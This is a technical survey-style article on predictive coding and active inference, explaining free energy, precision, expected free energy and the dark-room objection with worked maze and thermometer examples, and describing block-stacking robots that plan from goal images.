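# Predictive coding and active inference as accounts of goal-directed behaviour and attention in artificial agents

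## Basic ideas of prediction error, free energy and action

Predictive coding is a theory of perception from neuroscience. It holds that the brain constantly predicts what the senses are about to deliver, compares the prediction with the signal that arrives, and uses the difference, the prediction error, to correct its estimate of the world. Active inference extends the theory to behaviour. An agent can remove a prediction error by changing its estimate or by moving so that the signal matches the prediction. On this account, a person reaching for a cup first predicts what the arm and hand would feel while grasping it, and the muscles then produce those sensations by moving the arm and hand.

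In the nineteenth century the physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz described perception as unconscious inference, and twentieth-century cyberneticists treated control as the reduction of error. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, combined these ideas in one mathematical theory in a series of papers from 2003 onwards. Roboticists and AI researchers took up the mathematics because it might let them use one model and one cost function for perceiving, learning and acting. *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (Lanillos, Meo and colleagues, 2021) surveys robots that use the theory to work out where they are, control an arm, navigate and interact with people. Such an agent still needs goals, a memory and some way of directing attention, and researchers disagree about how far prediction alone supplies them.

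### Generative models and hidden causes

Predictive coding and active inference both start from a generative model, which can produce the observations an agent expects, given hidden causes. For example, a device might have to judge the temperature of a room from a noisy thermometer. The temperature is a latent variable, z, which the device cannot observe and has to infer from the thermometer reading, x, which is the observation. The model needs a prior, p(z), which gives the probability of each temperature before any reading comes in (rooms are mostly around 20 degrees, say). It also needs a likelihood, p(x|z), which gives the probability of each reading at a given temperature and so describes how noisy the thermometer is. The model is called generative because drawing a temperature from the prior and then a reading from the likelihood produces plausible thermometer data.

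Perception runs the model backwards, from the reading to the temperature. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the belief about the temperature after the reading:

p(z|x) = p(x|z) p(z) / p(x)

Here "belief" means a probability distribution and doesn't imply conscious opinion. The denominator in Bayes' rule, p(x), is hard to compute because the agent has to add up the probability of the reading over every possible state of the world. Bogacz (2017), in *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*, points out that this sum would already challenge a simple biological system, and that with many unknowns even mathematicians resort to numerical methods that need a lot of computation. The usual solution is variational inference. The agent keeps an approximate belief, q(z), with a simple shape such as a bell curve, which is described by just a mean and a variance, and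 adjusts those numbers until q is as close as possible to the true posterior.

### Predictions down, errors up

David Mumford proposed in 1992 that higher areas of the cortex send predictions down to lower areas, which send back the part that the predictions missed, called the prediction error. He ran no simulations, but Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard did in 1999, and their model made predictive coding influential. Each level of their network estimates the causes of activity in the level below and sends down a prediction of that activity. Units in the lower level subtract the prediction from the actual activity and send the error up. The higher level uses the error to revise its estimate and sends a new prediction. This cycle runs at all levels at once until the network settles. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) stress in *Predictive Coding* that only prediction errors travel up such a hierarchy,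 not raw sensory data.

Rao and Ballard trained a three-level network on patches from five natural images and found that the units carrying its prediction errors behaved like many cells in the visual cortex. These cells respond to a short bar but fall quiet when the bar extends beyond their own patch of the visual field, which is puzzling if they simply detect bars. In natural images a short edge usually belongs to a longer one, so the higher level predicts a long bar well and little error remains, whereas a short isolated bar goes against what the network has learned. Of 32 error units, 28 showed the effect, but only 5 still did when Rao and Ballard switched off the connections from the higher level. Prediction from above is therefore enough to produce such cells in a simulation, but this does not establish that the cortex works the same way, and Rao and Ballard themselves allowed that inhibition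 between neighbouring cells might account for some of these effects.

### Free energy

Friston later showed that the cost function behind this loop is a case of variational free energy, so that a network which reduces its prediction errors in this way performs approximate Bayesian inference. For a belief q(z) and an observation x, free energy is

F = KL[q(z) || p(z)] − E_q[ln p(x|z)]

The term KL[q(z) || p(z)] is the complexity. A KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so the complexity measures how far the belief has moved from the prior, and it is zero if the observation has not changed the belief. The term E_q[ln p(x|z)] is the accuracy, which is the log probability that the model gives to the actual observation, averaged over the belief. It has a minus sign in the free energy, so better predictions lower the free energy. A device that changed its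 belief to match every small fluctuation in the thermometer reading would have high accuracy but also high complexity, while one that always kept its prior would have zero complexity but predict the readings badly.

Some algebra turns the same quantity into

F = KL[q(z) || p(z|x)] − ln p(x)

The surprisal of an observation, −ln p(x), is large when the model gives the observation a low probability and zero when the model was certain of it. Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, use this term to avoid confusion with the feeling of surprise. Free energy F is the surprisal plus the KL divergence between the agent's belief q and the true posterior. A KL divergence is never negative, so F cannot fall below the surprisal. The surprisal is fixed for a given observation, so an agent that lowers F by changing q brings q closer to the true posterior,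 without having to compute p(x). Once q matches the posterior, F equals the surprisal, and changing q cannot reduce it further.

This free energy is different from the free energy of thermodynamics. Buckley and colleagues add that it is also not a directly measurable physical quantity, because its value in a brain depends on which probability distributions we assume the neurons encode. Artificial agents mostly avoid this problem because a designer has specified the distributions or trained a network to output them, so a program can compute F at every step.

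Machine-learning researchers call negative free energy the evidence lower bound. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (Taniguchi, Murata and colleagues, 2023) describes the loss used to train a world model, a network that learns how an agent's surroundings change and respond to its actions. This loss has the same two terms as free energy, called prediction error and regularisation. World models and predictive coding differ more in how they arrive at a belief. World models commonly use a trained network that maps observations directly to a belief, while classical predictive coding corrects the belief step by step for each new observation.

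### Precision and a worked example

Suppose that the prior and the likelihood are both bell curves and that the agent keeps only its single best estimate, μ. Free energy then reduces to squared prediction errors, each multiplied by its precision, plus a constant. Precision is the inverse of variance and sets how much weight a signal or belief gets. With prior mean m, prior precision π_p and observation precision π_x, and with a thermometer that reads the true temperature on average,

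F = ½ [π_p (μ − m)² + π_x (x − μ)²] + constant

An agent that moves its estimate downhill on this cost changes μ at the rate

π_x (x − μ) − π_p (μ − m)

Bogacz derives the general form of this rule. One part pulls the estimate towards the observation, the other pulls it back towards the prior, and the precisions set the strength of each. If the prior mean is 20 degrees with precision 1 and the thermometer reads 26 with precision 2, the estimate starts at 20 and rises.

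| Estimate | Pull towards the reading | Pull towards the prior | Cost (without the constant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 × 6 = 12 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 36 |
| 22 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 18 |
| 24 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 12 |
| 26 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 18 |

The estimate stops changing at 24, where the weighted errors cancel. The errors themselves remain, because the estimate is four degrees from the prior and two from the reading. If the thermometer's precision were only 0.5, the same reading of 26 would move the estimate only to 22, where a sensory error of 4 weighted by 0.5 balances a prior error of 2 weighted by 1.

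An observation can also depend nonlinearly on its cause. In Bogacz's example, an animal judges the size of food from the light it reflects, whose expected intensity is the square of the size. The animal expects a size of 3, the observed intensity is 2, and all variances are 1. The estimate settles at about 1.6, much closer to the 1.4 implied by the light alone than to the prior, because food of size 3 would be expected to produce an intensity of 9.

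The same errors also change the model itself, but more slowly. In the thermometer example, the estimate is four degrees above the prior mean, so the learning rule raises the prior mean slightly. After many warm rooms, the prior mean will be close to their typical temperature. Precisions can be learned too. Rao and Ballard's equations divided each error by a fixed noise variance, but Friston's version estimates the variance from the errors, so a signal that repeatedly differs from its prediction by a large amount is given less weight. Friston and others have also proposed that attention is the adjustment of precision, but this is disputed.

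### From perception to action

In the first version of the example, perception can reduce the cost only to 12. Up to a constant, this is the surprisal of a 26-degree reading when the model expects about 20. If the device could open a window, it could reduce the cost further by lowering the reading. The lowest possible cost would be 3 at a reading of 23 degrees and zero at 20.

Lanillos and colleagues describe active inference as two minimisations of the same cost, the free energy F. The agent picks the estimate that minimises F given its observation x, and the control signal that minimises F by changing x. In the original formulation, F has no separate term for action and depends on it only through x. The agent therefore needs a forward model, which predicts how its sensations will change when it moves, and roboticists have had to find their own ways of supplying one.

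The prior of "about 20 degrees", which was a guess about rooms in perception, works as a target in action. Buckley and colleagues discuss a case like this, an organism whose model prescribes a certain local temperature, and describe such expectations as encoding the organism's desires. The agent can reduce the error either by acting or by revising the expectation, and precision determines which it does. If the prior in the example had a precision of 0.01 instead of 1, the estimate would move to 25.97, and the weighted sensory error left to drive any action would drop from 4 to about 0.06. The device would register that the room is hot and do little to change it. A prior can therefore serve as a goal only if it is precise enough to withstand evidence that it is currently false.

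For a limb, the relevant observation is proprioception, the sense of one's own joint positions. Suppose an elbow is at 60 degrees and the model predicts 90. Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, proposed that the motor cortex sends this prediction to the spinal cord in place of a motor command. The 30-degree difference between the sensed and predicted angles then activates a reflex arc, a short pathway from the muscle's sensors to the spinal cord and back, which drives the muscles until the sensed angle matches the prediction. Their evidence is that the fibres descending from the motor cortex share many anatomical features with the top-down connections of the visual cortex. This similarity is easier to explain if both carry predictions than if the motor fibres carry commands that drive the muscles. *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* describes active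 inference as a predictive-coding scheme equipped with classical reflex arcs.

A robot usually has a PID controller, a feedback loop that drives a joint to its target by adding three terms. The proportional term pushes in proportion to the present error, so a 30-degree error produces ten times the push of a 3-degree error. The integral term accumulates the error over time. If a load in the gripper holds the joint at 85 degrees when the target is 90, the 5-degree error keeps adding up until the motor pushes hard enough to close it. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and damps the swing past the target. Millidge and colleagues present a proof by Manuel Baltieri and Christopher Buckley that PID control is a special case of predictive coding in which the generative model is linear and each action changes the observation one for one. In this case, the controller's three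 tuning constants are precisions. At this level, active inference is familiar engineering in a different notation, but it also provides a way to learn the constants and to handle joints that respond nonlinearly.

The scheme does not explain where the 90-degree target comes from. Correcting the current error works when every step towards the goal also reduces that error, but it fails when the agent must first move away from the goal, as when a gripper has to back away from a cup to get round a bottle. Millidge and colleagues argue that predictive coding alone cannot solve such problems and assumes that something else has already solved them and supplied the targets. They compare it to the small controllers built into a robot's motors, which carry out a plan made elsewhere. Later versions of active inference try to address this by scoring whole courses of action with a further quantity, the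 expected free energy.

### Three ideas that often run together

Ciria, Schillaci and colleagues (2021) complain in *Predictive Processing in Cognitive Robotics* that writers use "predictive coding", "active inference" and "free-energy principle" almost interchangeably, and that it is often unclear which a given robot implements.

Predictive coding is a scheme for perception and learning in which predictions flow down a hierarchy and errors flow up. Strictly, it is one algorithm for minimising free energy when the distributions are Gaussian. It does not require action. It was first used in neuroscience in 1982, to explain how cells in the retina remove predictable detail from an image, and engineers had already used the same method to compress video by sending only what changed from one frame to the next.

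Active inference extends these ideas to action, with an agent acting to bring about what it predicts or prefers. Ciria and colleagues use the term only for action and call the perceptual half "perceptual inference", while Taniguchi and colleagues apply it to perception, control and learning together. Active inference does not require predictive coding. Many active inference agents use discrete states instead of continuous quantities, and Millidge and colleagues note that the updates in such models do not directly involve prediction errors.

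The free-energy principle is a much broader claim, about all systems that persist. Buckley and colleagues reconstruct the argument as follows. An organism can live only within a limited range of conditions. A fish, for example, is nearly always in water and dies if it spends long out of it. To survive, an organism must therefore avoid sensory states that are improbable for its kind, meaning those with high surprisal. It cannot compute surprisal, so it must instead minimise free energy, an upper bound on surprisal that it can compute. Proponents apply the argument to processes ranging from the millisecond dynamics of neurons to evolution over tens of millions of years.

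Evidence for one of these claims only partly supports the others. A robot arm that reaches its target by minimising free energy shows that the method works on that arm, but the method would work equally well if the principle were false of living things. Recordings from the visual cortex that fit predictive coding provide little evidence about whether an agent should choose its goals in the same way.

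Friston's group holds that an agent needs no separate notion of reward. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009), Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel had a simulated agent solve the mountain-car problem, a standard test for reward-based learning, using only prior expectations. Jun Tani's group at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology builds robots using closely related mathematics, but treats a goal as an observation to reach and has a trained recurrent network infer the latent variables that lead to it. Other researchers see active inference as a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn to maximise reward. Millidge and colleagues equate the built-in goals of active inference with reward functions, and *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) reports that the two fields usually differ considerably in their aims and algorithms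 but have recently been converging on similar ideas. Sceptics doubt that the free-energy principle explains as much as its proponents claim. Researchers who use these models also disagree about whether the generative model has to mirror the structure of the world or only be good enough for the agent to get what it prefers.

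## Goals as preferred outcomes in the account of Friston and colleagues

Predictive coding does not explain where a target such as the 90-degree elbow comes from. Friston and his collaborators propose that an agent's model includes expectations about the agent's own future, and that these expectations are its goals. A thirsty animal's model assigns a high probability to drinking, and the animal acts to bring about the expected observation. In their view, it therefore needs no separate reward signal.

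The case for this view rests largely on the value of information. *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) describes a game with three arms. One of the two outer arms raises the player's winnings and the other lowers them, but the player does not know which is which and cannot switch after choosing one. The centre arm pays nothing but shows which outer arm pays. Every fixed sequence of moves has the same expected payoff, so a player who ranks sequences by expected payoff has no reason to start in the centre. The centre arm is valuable only while the player does not know which outer arm pays.

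Friston and colleagues therefore score an action partly by how it would change the agent's beliefs. They measure this part in the same unit as the preferences, the natural logarithm of a probability, so information and reward can be added without a conversion factor. Older theories are special cases of this account. The score reduces to curiosity if the agent has no preferences, and the scheme reduces to conventional reinforcement learning and optimal control if there is no uncertainty about hidden states.

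### The discrete scheme

Most of this work uses a finite set of states and divides time into steps. For example, a rat starts at the centre of a small maze. A treat is equally likely to be in the left or the right arm, a shock is in the other, and a cue in the lower arm shows where the treat is. The hidden state combines the rat's location, which it can always observe, with the context (treat on the left or right), which it has to infer. The generative model consists of four tables.

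| Table | Contents | In the maze |
|---|---|---|
| A, likelihood | Probability of each observation in each hidden state | In the lower arm, with the treat on the left, the cue reads "left" |
| B, transitions | Probability of each next state, given the present state and an action | "Go left" moves the rat to the left arm and leaves the context alone |
| C, preferences | Probability of each outcome under the agent's goals | Treat 0.80, nothing 0.18, shock 0.02 |
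| D, initial states | Belief at the start of a trial | Centre for certain, treat on the left 0.5 |

Perception uses A, B and D. After each action, the agent uses B to project its belief forward, then updates this belief by Bayes' rule, with A supplying the likelihood of the new observation. If the cue were right only 95% of the time, as in the simulations of Friston and colleagues, the reading "left" would raise the belief that the treat is on the left from 0.5 to 0.95. The agent learns by adding the context it inferred in each trial to a running tally, which gives the next trial's D.

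C plays no part in this updating. In the thermometer example, a single prior had to serve as both guess and target. Lanillos and colleagues describe the same arrangement in robots, where preferences drive both the robot's estimate of its state and its movements. The discrete agent keeps guess and target separate, so it can be certain that it is in the shock arm and still prefer treats.

To plan, the agent compares policies, which here are sequences of actions such as "go to the cue, then go left". It turns their scores into probabilities with a softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

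Q(π) = exp[−E(π) − F(π) − G(π)] / (sum of the same expression over all policies)

E(π) represents habit and is low for policies that the agent favours regardless of their consequences. F(π) is the variational free energy of the policy, which is low if the policy explains the observations so far. G(π) is the expected free energy, which scores the observations still to come. The agent then samples an action from these probabilities or takes the most probable one.

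### Two ways of writing the expected free energy

For a single future step, let Q(s|π) and Q(o|π) be the hidden states and outcomes that the agent predicts under a policy, and let P(o) be its preferences. Then

G(π) = KL[Q(o|π) || P(o)] + E_Q(s|π)[H[P(o|s)]]

The first term is the risk, which measures how far the predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones. The second is the ambiguity. H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, so the ambiguity is high if observations would remain uncertain even to an agent that knew the hidden state. A flawless cue has zero ambiguity. The same quantity can also take this form:

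G(π) = −E_Q(o|π)[KL[Q(s|o,π) || Q(s|π)]] − E_Q(o|π)[ln P(o)]

The first term is the negative of the expected information gain, or epistemic value, which measures how much the observation is expected to change the agent's belief about hidden states. The second is the negative of the expected log preference, where the log preference plays the role of reward. The two forms are equal because the risk is the negative entropy of the predicted outcomes minus the expected log preference, and the information gain is this entropy minus the ambiguity.

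Friston and colleagues often place preferences on hidden states instead of outcomes. This makes the risk at least as large, and the second form then gives only a lower bound on G. If the agent is also unsure of its tables, a further information gain, called novelty, lowers G for actions whose effects it has yet to learn. Researchers also dispute whether G follows from the free-energy principle.

### The cue example

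The rat can look at the cue, enter the left arm or stay where it is. The table omits the right arm because it scores the same as the left. The rat has no preference about what the cue reads, but it does prefer some outcomes to others. Under those preferences, a treat has a surprisal of −ln 0.80 = 0.22, nothing has −ln 0.18 = 1.71 and a shock has −ln 0.02 = 3.91.

| Action | Minus expected log preference | Information gain | G | Probability |
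|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the cue | 1.71 | 0.69 | 1.02 | 0.45 |
| Enter the left arm | 2.07 | 0.69 | 1.37 | 0.32 |
| Stay | 1.71 | 0 | 1.71 | 0.23 |

(The G column uses unrounded values.) Looking and entering are equally informative because either would settle a fifty-fifty question, an information gain of ln 2 = 0.69. Entering is worse because it risks a shock. Without the information term, looking and staying tie at 1.71, with a probability of 0.37 each. Friston and colleagues saw this tie in simulation, where their rat without epistemic value sometimes stayed at the centre and learned nothing about where the reward was.

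Once the cue has shown "left", the agent has nothing more to learn. Entering the left arm then scores 0.22, while looking again or staying scores 1.71. Ambiguity is zero throughout, so G consists entirely of risk. If the cue were right 95% of the time, its ambiguity would be 0.20, which would raise the score for looking to 1.22. If it were right only half the time, looking would score 1.71, the same as staying.

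Staying has the worst score, but the softmax still gives it a probability of 0.23. Modellers often multiply G by a policy precision, γ, to make the choice more decisive. With γ = 4, the probabilities become about 0.77, 0.19 and 0.05.

Suppose the treat is usually on the left and the rat's tally comes to reflect this. Looking and entering remain equally informative, so the choice depends only on how well their expected outcomes match the rat's preferences. Entering becomes the better option once the rat's belief that the treat is on the left exceeds 0.60. The rat then stops consulting the cue, although no rule specifies when to stop exploring.

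### Why later versions plan on imagined observations

The scores so far cover one step. For longer plans, the usual discrete scheme scores each step from the agent's current beliefs and adds the scores. In the example, "look, then go left" scores 1.02 + 1.37 = 2.40, while "look, then look again" scores 2.04. The planner prefers to read the cue twice because it counts the same information twice and cannot represent a second move that depends on what the cue showed.

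Sophisticated inference, the subject of the 2020 paper, fixes this. "Sophistication" is an economics term for having beliefs about beliefs. For each observation that an action might produce, the agent works out the belief it would then hold and scores its next actions under that belief. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025), which extends the method to cooperating agents, defines the G of an action as that action's own preference and information terms plus the average G of the actions that would follow. In the maze, either reading of the cue leads to a known treat at 0.22, so looking first scores 1.02 + 0.22 = 1.24 if the rat then makes the best move. Staying first and looking afterwards scores 2.74. Entering the left arm without looking and having to stay there scores 3.44. The probability of looking first rises from 0.45 to 0.75.

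The tree of possible futures grows very quickly, so Friston and colleagues stop following a branch when its probability falls below 1/16. They tested the method on a simulated rat that made two moves in each of 32 trials, with the reward always on the left after the first few. The rat that planned two moves ahead visited the cue confidently and began going straight to the reward at trial 16. A rat that planned one move ahead was less confident and switched earlier, at trial 10. In the worked example, a two-move planner that must remain in the arm it enters likewise consults the cue for longer, stopping only when its belief passes 0.80. When the experimenters made the cue's location mildly unpleasant, the two-move rat still went there, whereas the one-move rat stayed at the centre and learned nothing.

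Planning further ahead also lets an agent take detours, which it can't do if it only corrects its current error. In an 8×8 maze with unpleasant squares, rats that planned one or three moves ahead got stuck behind a barrier near the goal. A rat that planned four moves ahead took the shortest route, even though parts of it led away from the goal.

It is less clear how much of this success comes from the information term. In the example, a rat that counted only preferences, but based its plans on imagined observations, would also look at the cue first, because the cue helps it get the treat. Looking first scores 1.71 + 0.22 = 1.94, against 3.43 for sitting still. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning also plans over future beliefs in this way. Expected free energy adds a drive to gather information beyond the needs of the task, which is an advantage only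 if the information later proves useful.

Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, separated the two ingredients in a task called the Reactivity Maze. The agent can take a safe outcome worth 0.33 or try for a hidden goal worth 1, at the risk of −1 for the wrong location. A cue reveals the goal but then drops the agent at a random place, so the right next move depends on where it lands. Over 100 episodes, sophisticated inference reached the goal 95% of the time, compared with 12% for standard planning with G, which scores fixed action sequences.

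They also reproduced sophisticated behaviour without a tree search. One agent minimised a single free energy over states and actions together, and reached the goal in 98% of episodes. When they barred its later actions from depending on the states it might reach, it still visited the cue every time but reached the goal in only 1% of episodes. Two versions without an information term never visited the cue. Both let imagined later moves depend on the hidden goal whether or not the agent had seen the cue, so visiting it probably had no value in their planning. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with the arithmetic above.

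### The dark-room objection

If an agent acts to avoid surprise, it should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in it would surprise the agent, but animals do not live like this. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discussed this objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher, and Sun and Firestone revived it in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020). Friston and colleagues had already addressed a related difficulty in their 2009 paper, where they conceded that sampling the world to confirm expectations might seem to rule out exploration, and suggested that random search could supply it.

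The main reply is that surprise depends on the agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes input that is unpredictable in itself from input that is improbable for a particular agent given its inherited or learned prior beliefs, such as an aversion to dehydration. Most agents would find it very surprising to be shut in a dark room. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) adds that a bat might well expect to spend long periods in the dark. In the maze example, staying at the centre is perfectly predictable but still the worst option, because the rat gives "nothing" a preference of only 0.18.

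A second reply, from Seth, Millidge and colleagues in *Curious Inferences*, is that an agent planning over sequences of actions with a suitable free energy also seeks information, which leads it out of the room. Friston and colleagues' simulations support this for their own agent. When they removed the rat's preferences about location and left it ignorant of which squares in the 8×8 maze were unpleasant, it explored nearly every square in 64 moves. When they also removed the information terms, it returned to its starting square after one move and stayed there for the rest of the run.

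Curiosity alone does not keep an agent out of the dark room, because it ends once there is nothing left to learn. If the maze rat's preferences were swapped, with 0.80 for "nothing" and 0.18 for a treat, it would look at the cue once, because looking would still be informative, and then stay at the centre for good, with a penalty of 0.22 per step. The same equations can therefore describe an agent that leaves the dark room or one that stays in it, depending on the preference table.

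The account avoids the dark-room problem by assuming in its model that animals want food, water and company, which is what a theory of motivation has to explain. It also uses "expect" in two senses. The rat in the shock arm expects a shock in the sense that it predicts one, and expects a treat in the sense that it prefers one. People can likewise be sure of bad news without trying to bring it about, so a theory that reduces wanting to predicting has to specify which predictions count as wants.

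In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark propose that the predictions that act as goals are those with high precision. Some, such as predictions about the body's internal state, have high precision from birth, while others acquire it through habit or from parents and peers. The authors accept that priorities among these predictions can change, as in a hunger strike. This account at least suggests where to look for the origin of goals. But calling such predictions optimistic, as the paper does, explains little. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* notes that an agent that sought out the dark room would do so on the same supposedly optimistic grounds, because it would expect to find itself there.

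The philosopher Klein objects more generally that a theory can fit all the behaviour without describing how the brain produces it. Behaviour may not even be enough to identify an agent's preferences. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) simulated agents with bodily needs and found that strengthening a preference and raising the precision of a bodily signal could produce the same survival, so an observer who saw only survival could not tell which had changed. But agents with stronger preferences visited a narrower range of bodily states and so learned less about the others.

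For someone building an agent, the objection matters less. A designer can simply write down the preferences, and has to decide how.

### How to specify a preference

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, compared four ways of specifying an agent's preferences in a 3×3 grid. Each agent started in the top left corner and had the bottom right as its goal. It could see where it was but had to learn what its actions did. A hard preference puts nearly all the probability on one tile, while a soft one spreads it according to distance from the goal. In goal shaping, the designer writes a different preference for each time step so that the preferences trace a route. Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

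With hard preferences and goal shaping, all ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. With soft preferences and shaping, they were slower and still failed occasionally after the main learning phase. Without shaping, agents with either kind of preference improved at first, but the share that reached the goal fell sharply at around episode 50. It recovered quickly and stayed at 60% or more in most later episodes. Without shaping, soft preferences did slightly better than hard ones.

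The drop at episode 50 comes from the risk term. A vague prediction can be closer to a sharp preference than a confident prediction of something else. Suppose the preference is 0.92 for the goal tile and 0.01 for each of the other eight. An agent that has learned a successful four-move route confidently predicts that the first three moves end on other tiles, at a risk of 4.61 each, and the route's total risk is about 13.9. If the agent cannot predict a route's effects at all, it gives every tile a probability of 1/9 at every step. The risk is then 1.91 per step and about 7.6 in total, so the unfamiliar route looks better than the proven one. With goal shaping, the proven route matches the preference at every step and its total risk is only about 0.3.

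The free energy F is high for routes whose effects are uncertain, which partly cancels the advantage. The agents also chose each action by adding up the probabilities of all the policies that recommended it, so a single overrated policy rarely determined the choice. The effect is also useful because it pushes the agent to try neglected routes, independently of the novelty terms. Agents without shaping discovered all six routes to the goal and learned more about how the grid works, while shaped agents settled on one route. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the unshaped agents might cope better if something blocked a path, but they did not test this.

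They conclude that specifying a preference amounts to designing a reward function, with hard and soft preferences corresponding to sparse and dense rewards. Similarly, Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, give their agent a known reward function, r(o), and make the preference proportional to exp(r(o)). If the designer doubles every reward, information counts for half as much relative to the goal. The designer therefore still sets the weight of information against reward through the scale of the preference, although the theory seemed to make this unnecessary. Their agent succeeded on the three problems they tested at scales from a tenth of their chosen value up to that value.

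Preferences can also vary with the situation. *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (Poschl, 2025) bundles preferences, habits and policy precision into a few profiles, which the agent mixes according to its belief about the current context. In a task where the better option changes from time to time, this model described choices better than models with one fixed or uncertainty-driven precision. Most of the adaptation came through habits (E), and little through precision. So an agent's behaviour can change with context even if what it prefers and how decisively it acts stay much the same.

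### Agents that do not know their own actions

Engineers usually assume that an agent knows what it has just done. The brain may record its actions by making a copy of each motor command, called an efference copy. But if the motor cortex sends predictions that reflexes carry out, as Adams and colleagues proposed, the agent's model may contain no record of its actions. The agent then has to infer from its observations what it has been doing.

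In the discrete scheme, an action-aware agent knows its past actions, so its policies differ only in the future. An action-unaware agent treats each policy as a complete sequence of actions from the start of the episode. It uses F to judge which sequence it has probably been following, and G to judge which is worth continuing. If the rat finds itself in the left arm, policies that began by going right have a high F and lose probability.

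*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025), by Torresan and others, compares action-aware and action-unaware agents. Ten agents of each kind learned a T-shaped maze over 100 episodes, with 64 possible policies. The action-aware agents all succeeded fairly consistently from episode 33. The action-unaware agents did so from episode 36 and made a few more mistakes. In a 3×3 grid with 256 policies, all the action-aware agents first succeeded in episode 37, and all the action-unaware agents in episode 38. Success rates then fell below 50% in some episodes, further for the action-unaware agents, before mostly recovering to more than 60%.

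In these tasks, an agent therefore loses little by not knowing its own actions. But the agents could see their location directly and every action had a fixed effect, so they could infer most of their actions from successive positions. If observations were noisy or actions sometimes failed, several action sequences would fit the same observations, and the disadvantage could be much larger.

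## Goals as target observations in the account of Tani and colleagues

The designer of a discrete agent like Friston's rat specifies its goal as a table of probabilities over outcomes. In the robots of Tani's group, the goal is a target observation, often an image of the completed task. Each robot has one neural network, trained only to predict what the robot will see and feel. The network is recurrent, so it carries an internal state from one time step to the next and can generate a long sequence of images and movements from a single starting point. The robot plans by searching for the latent state from which the network predicts the target observation. Neither training nor planning uses a reward signal.

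### Predicting movements as well as images

Robot planners often use a forward model to search for motor commands. Tani used one in early work on a mobile robot in a maze, where the planner adjusted a sequence of turns until the predicted final sensation matched the goal. Matsumoto and Tani (2020), in *Goal-Directed Planning for Habituated Agents by Active Inference*, explain why this kind of search becomes difficult for an arm with many joints. Nobody can train the model on every combination of commands, so a planner free to try any combination may choose one that the model wrongly predicts will succeed.

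Their own network receives no motor commands. It uses its latent state to predict the next joint angles and the next image or object positions. A feedback controller, such as a PID controller, then moves the joints to the predicted angles. Adams, Shipp and Friston proposed a similar division of labour between the motor cortex and the spinal reflexes.

The search is manageable because the network learns from recordings of real movements. An arm can move in countless ways, but the recordings contain only a few kinds of movement, which Matsumoto and Tani call habituated trajectories. A small number of latent variables can tell these apart. The planner searches over those variables, so the movements it considers mostly resemble practised ones. This also narrows the range of movements the agent can plan. In one simulation, an agent had learned paths to a goal area on the left and another on the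 right. When Matsumoto and Tani set goals midway between the two, the planned paths turned left and missed them.

### The block-stacking robot

*Goal-Directed Behavior under Variational Predictive Coding* (Jung, Matsumoto and Tani, 2019) gives a simple example of the approach, in which a robot arm had to stack a red, a green and a blue cube in the order shown in a goal image. To collect data, a program placed the cubes at random positions on a grid and moved the arm through the stacking, while a fixed camera and the joint sensors recorded 300 sequences for training and 45 for testing.

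Three cubes can be stacked in six orders. The training recordings covered the four with red or green at the bottom, and Jung and colleagues kept the two with blue at the bottom for the tests. They also used a different grid of cube positions in the tests, so the network had to plan for unfamiliar layouts and sometimes for a stack that was not in the training recordings.

Each image had 64×64 pixels, and the network predicted six joint angles. It handled roughly three time steps per second, so a plan of 100 steps covered about 35 seconds of movement.

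The network has two streams, loosely modelled on two visual pathways in the brain. The dorsal stream processes the whole image at reduced resolution, and the ventral stream processes the part inside an attention window in finer detail. Each stream has three layers for vision and three for movement, with connections up and down the layers and sideways between vision and movement. A further layer, the integration network, joins the two streams and sends its activity back to both at the next step. The whole network predicts the next image, the next joint angles and the next position and size of the attention window. A separate image memory keeps a picture of the cubes for when the arm hides them.

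Jung and colleagues gave every training recording its own initial state, s₀, from which the network should regenerate that recording. The initial state is a random draw from a bell curve whose mean and standard deviation the network learns. All recordings share a single prior, which is also a learned bell curve. The training loss for one recording is

L = image error + joint error + β KL[q(s₀) || p(s₀)]

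with the errors added up over all time steps. This is a variational free energy with a weight β on the complexity term. Jung and colleagues set β to only 0.00001, so the prior pulls very weakly on the initial states. During training, the input at each step was 90% the network's own previous prediction and 10% the recorded value, so the network learned to continue a sequence with little help from the data.

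Only the initial draw in the sequence is random, so the initial state has to specify the whole course of action. Jung and colleagues compare this state to an intention that the brain prepares before a movement begins.

### Planning from a goal image

To plan, the network receives the images and joint angles of the first five steps, which show where the cubes and the arm are. It also receives one image of the finished stack as the target for step 100. The planning loss is

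L_plan = (image error + joint error, summed over steps 1 to 5) + image error at step 100 + β KL[q(s₀) || p(s₀)]

Only the network's training determines what happens between steps 6 and 99. The search runs as follows:

1. The belief about the initial state starts at the learned prior.
2. The program draws 16 initial states from this belief, generates a sequence of images and joint angles from each, and computes their losses.
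3. It takes the sequence with the lowest loss and sends its errors back through the network to correct the mean and standard deviation of the belief. The network's weights stay fixed.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for 50 rounds.
5. It runs the whole procedure six times and keeps the sequence with the lowest loss as the plan.

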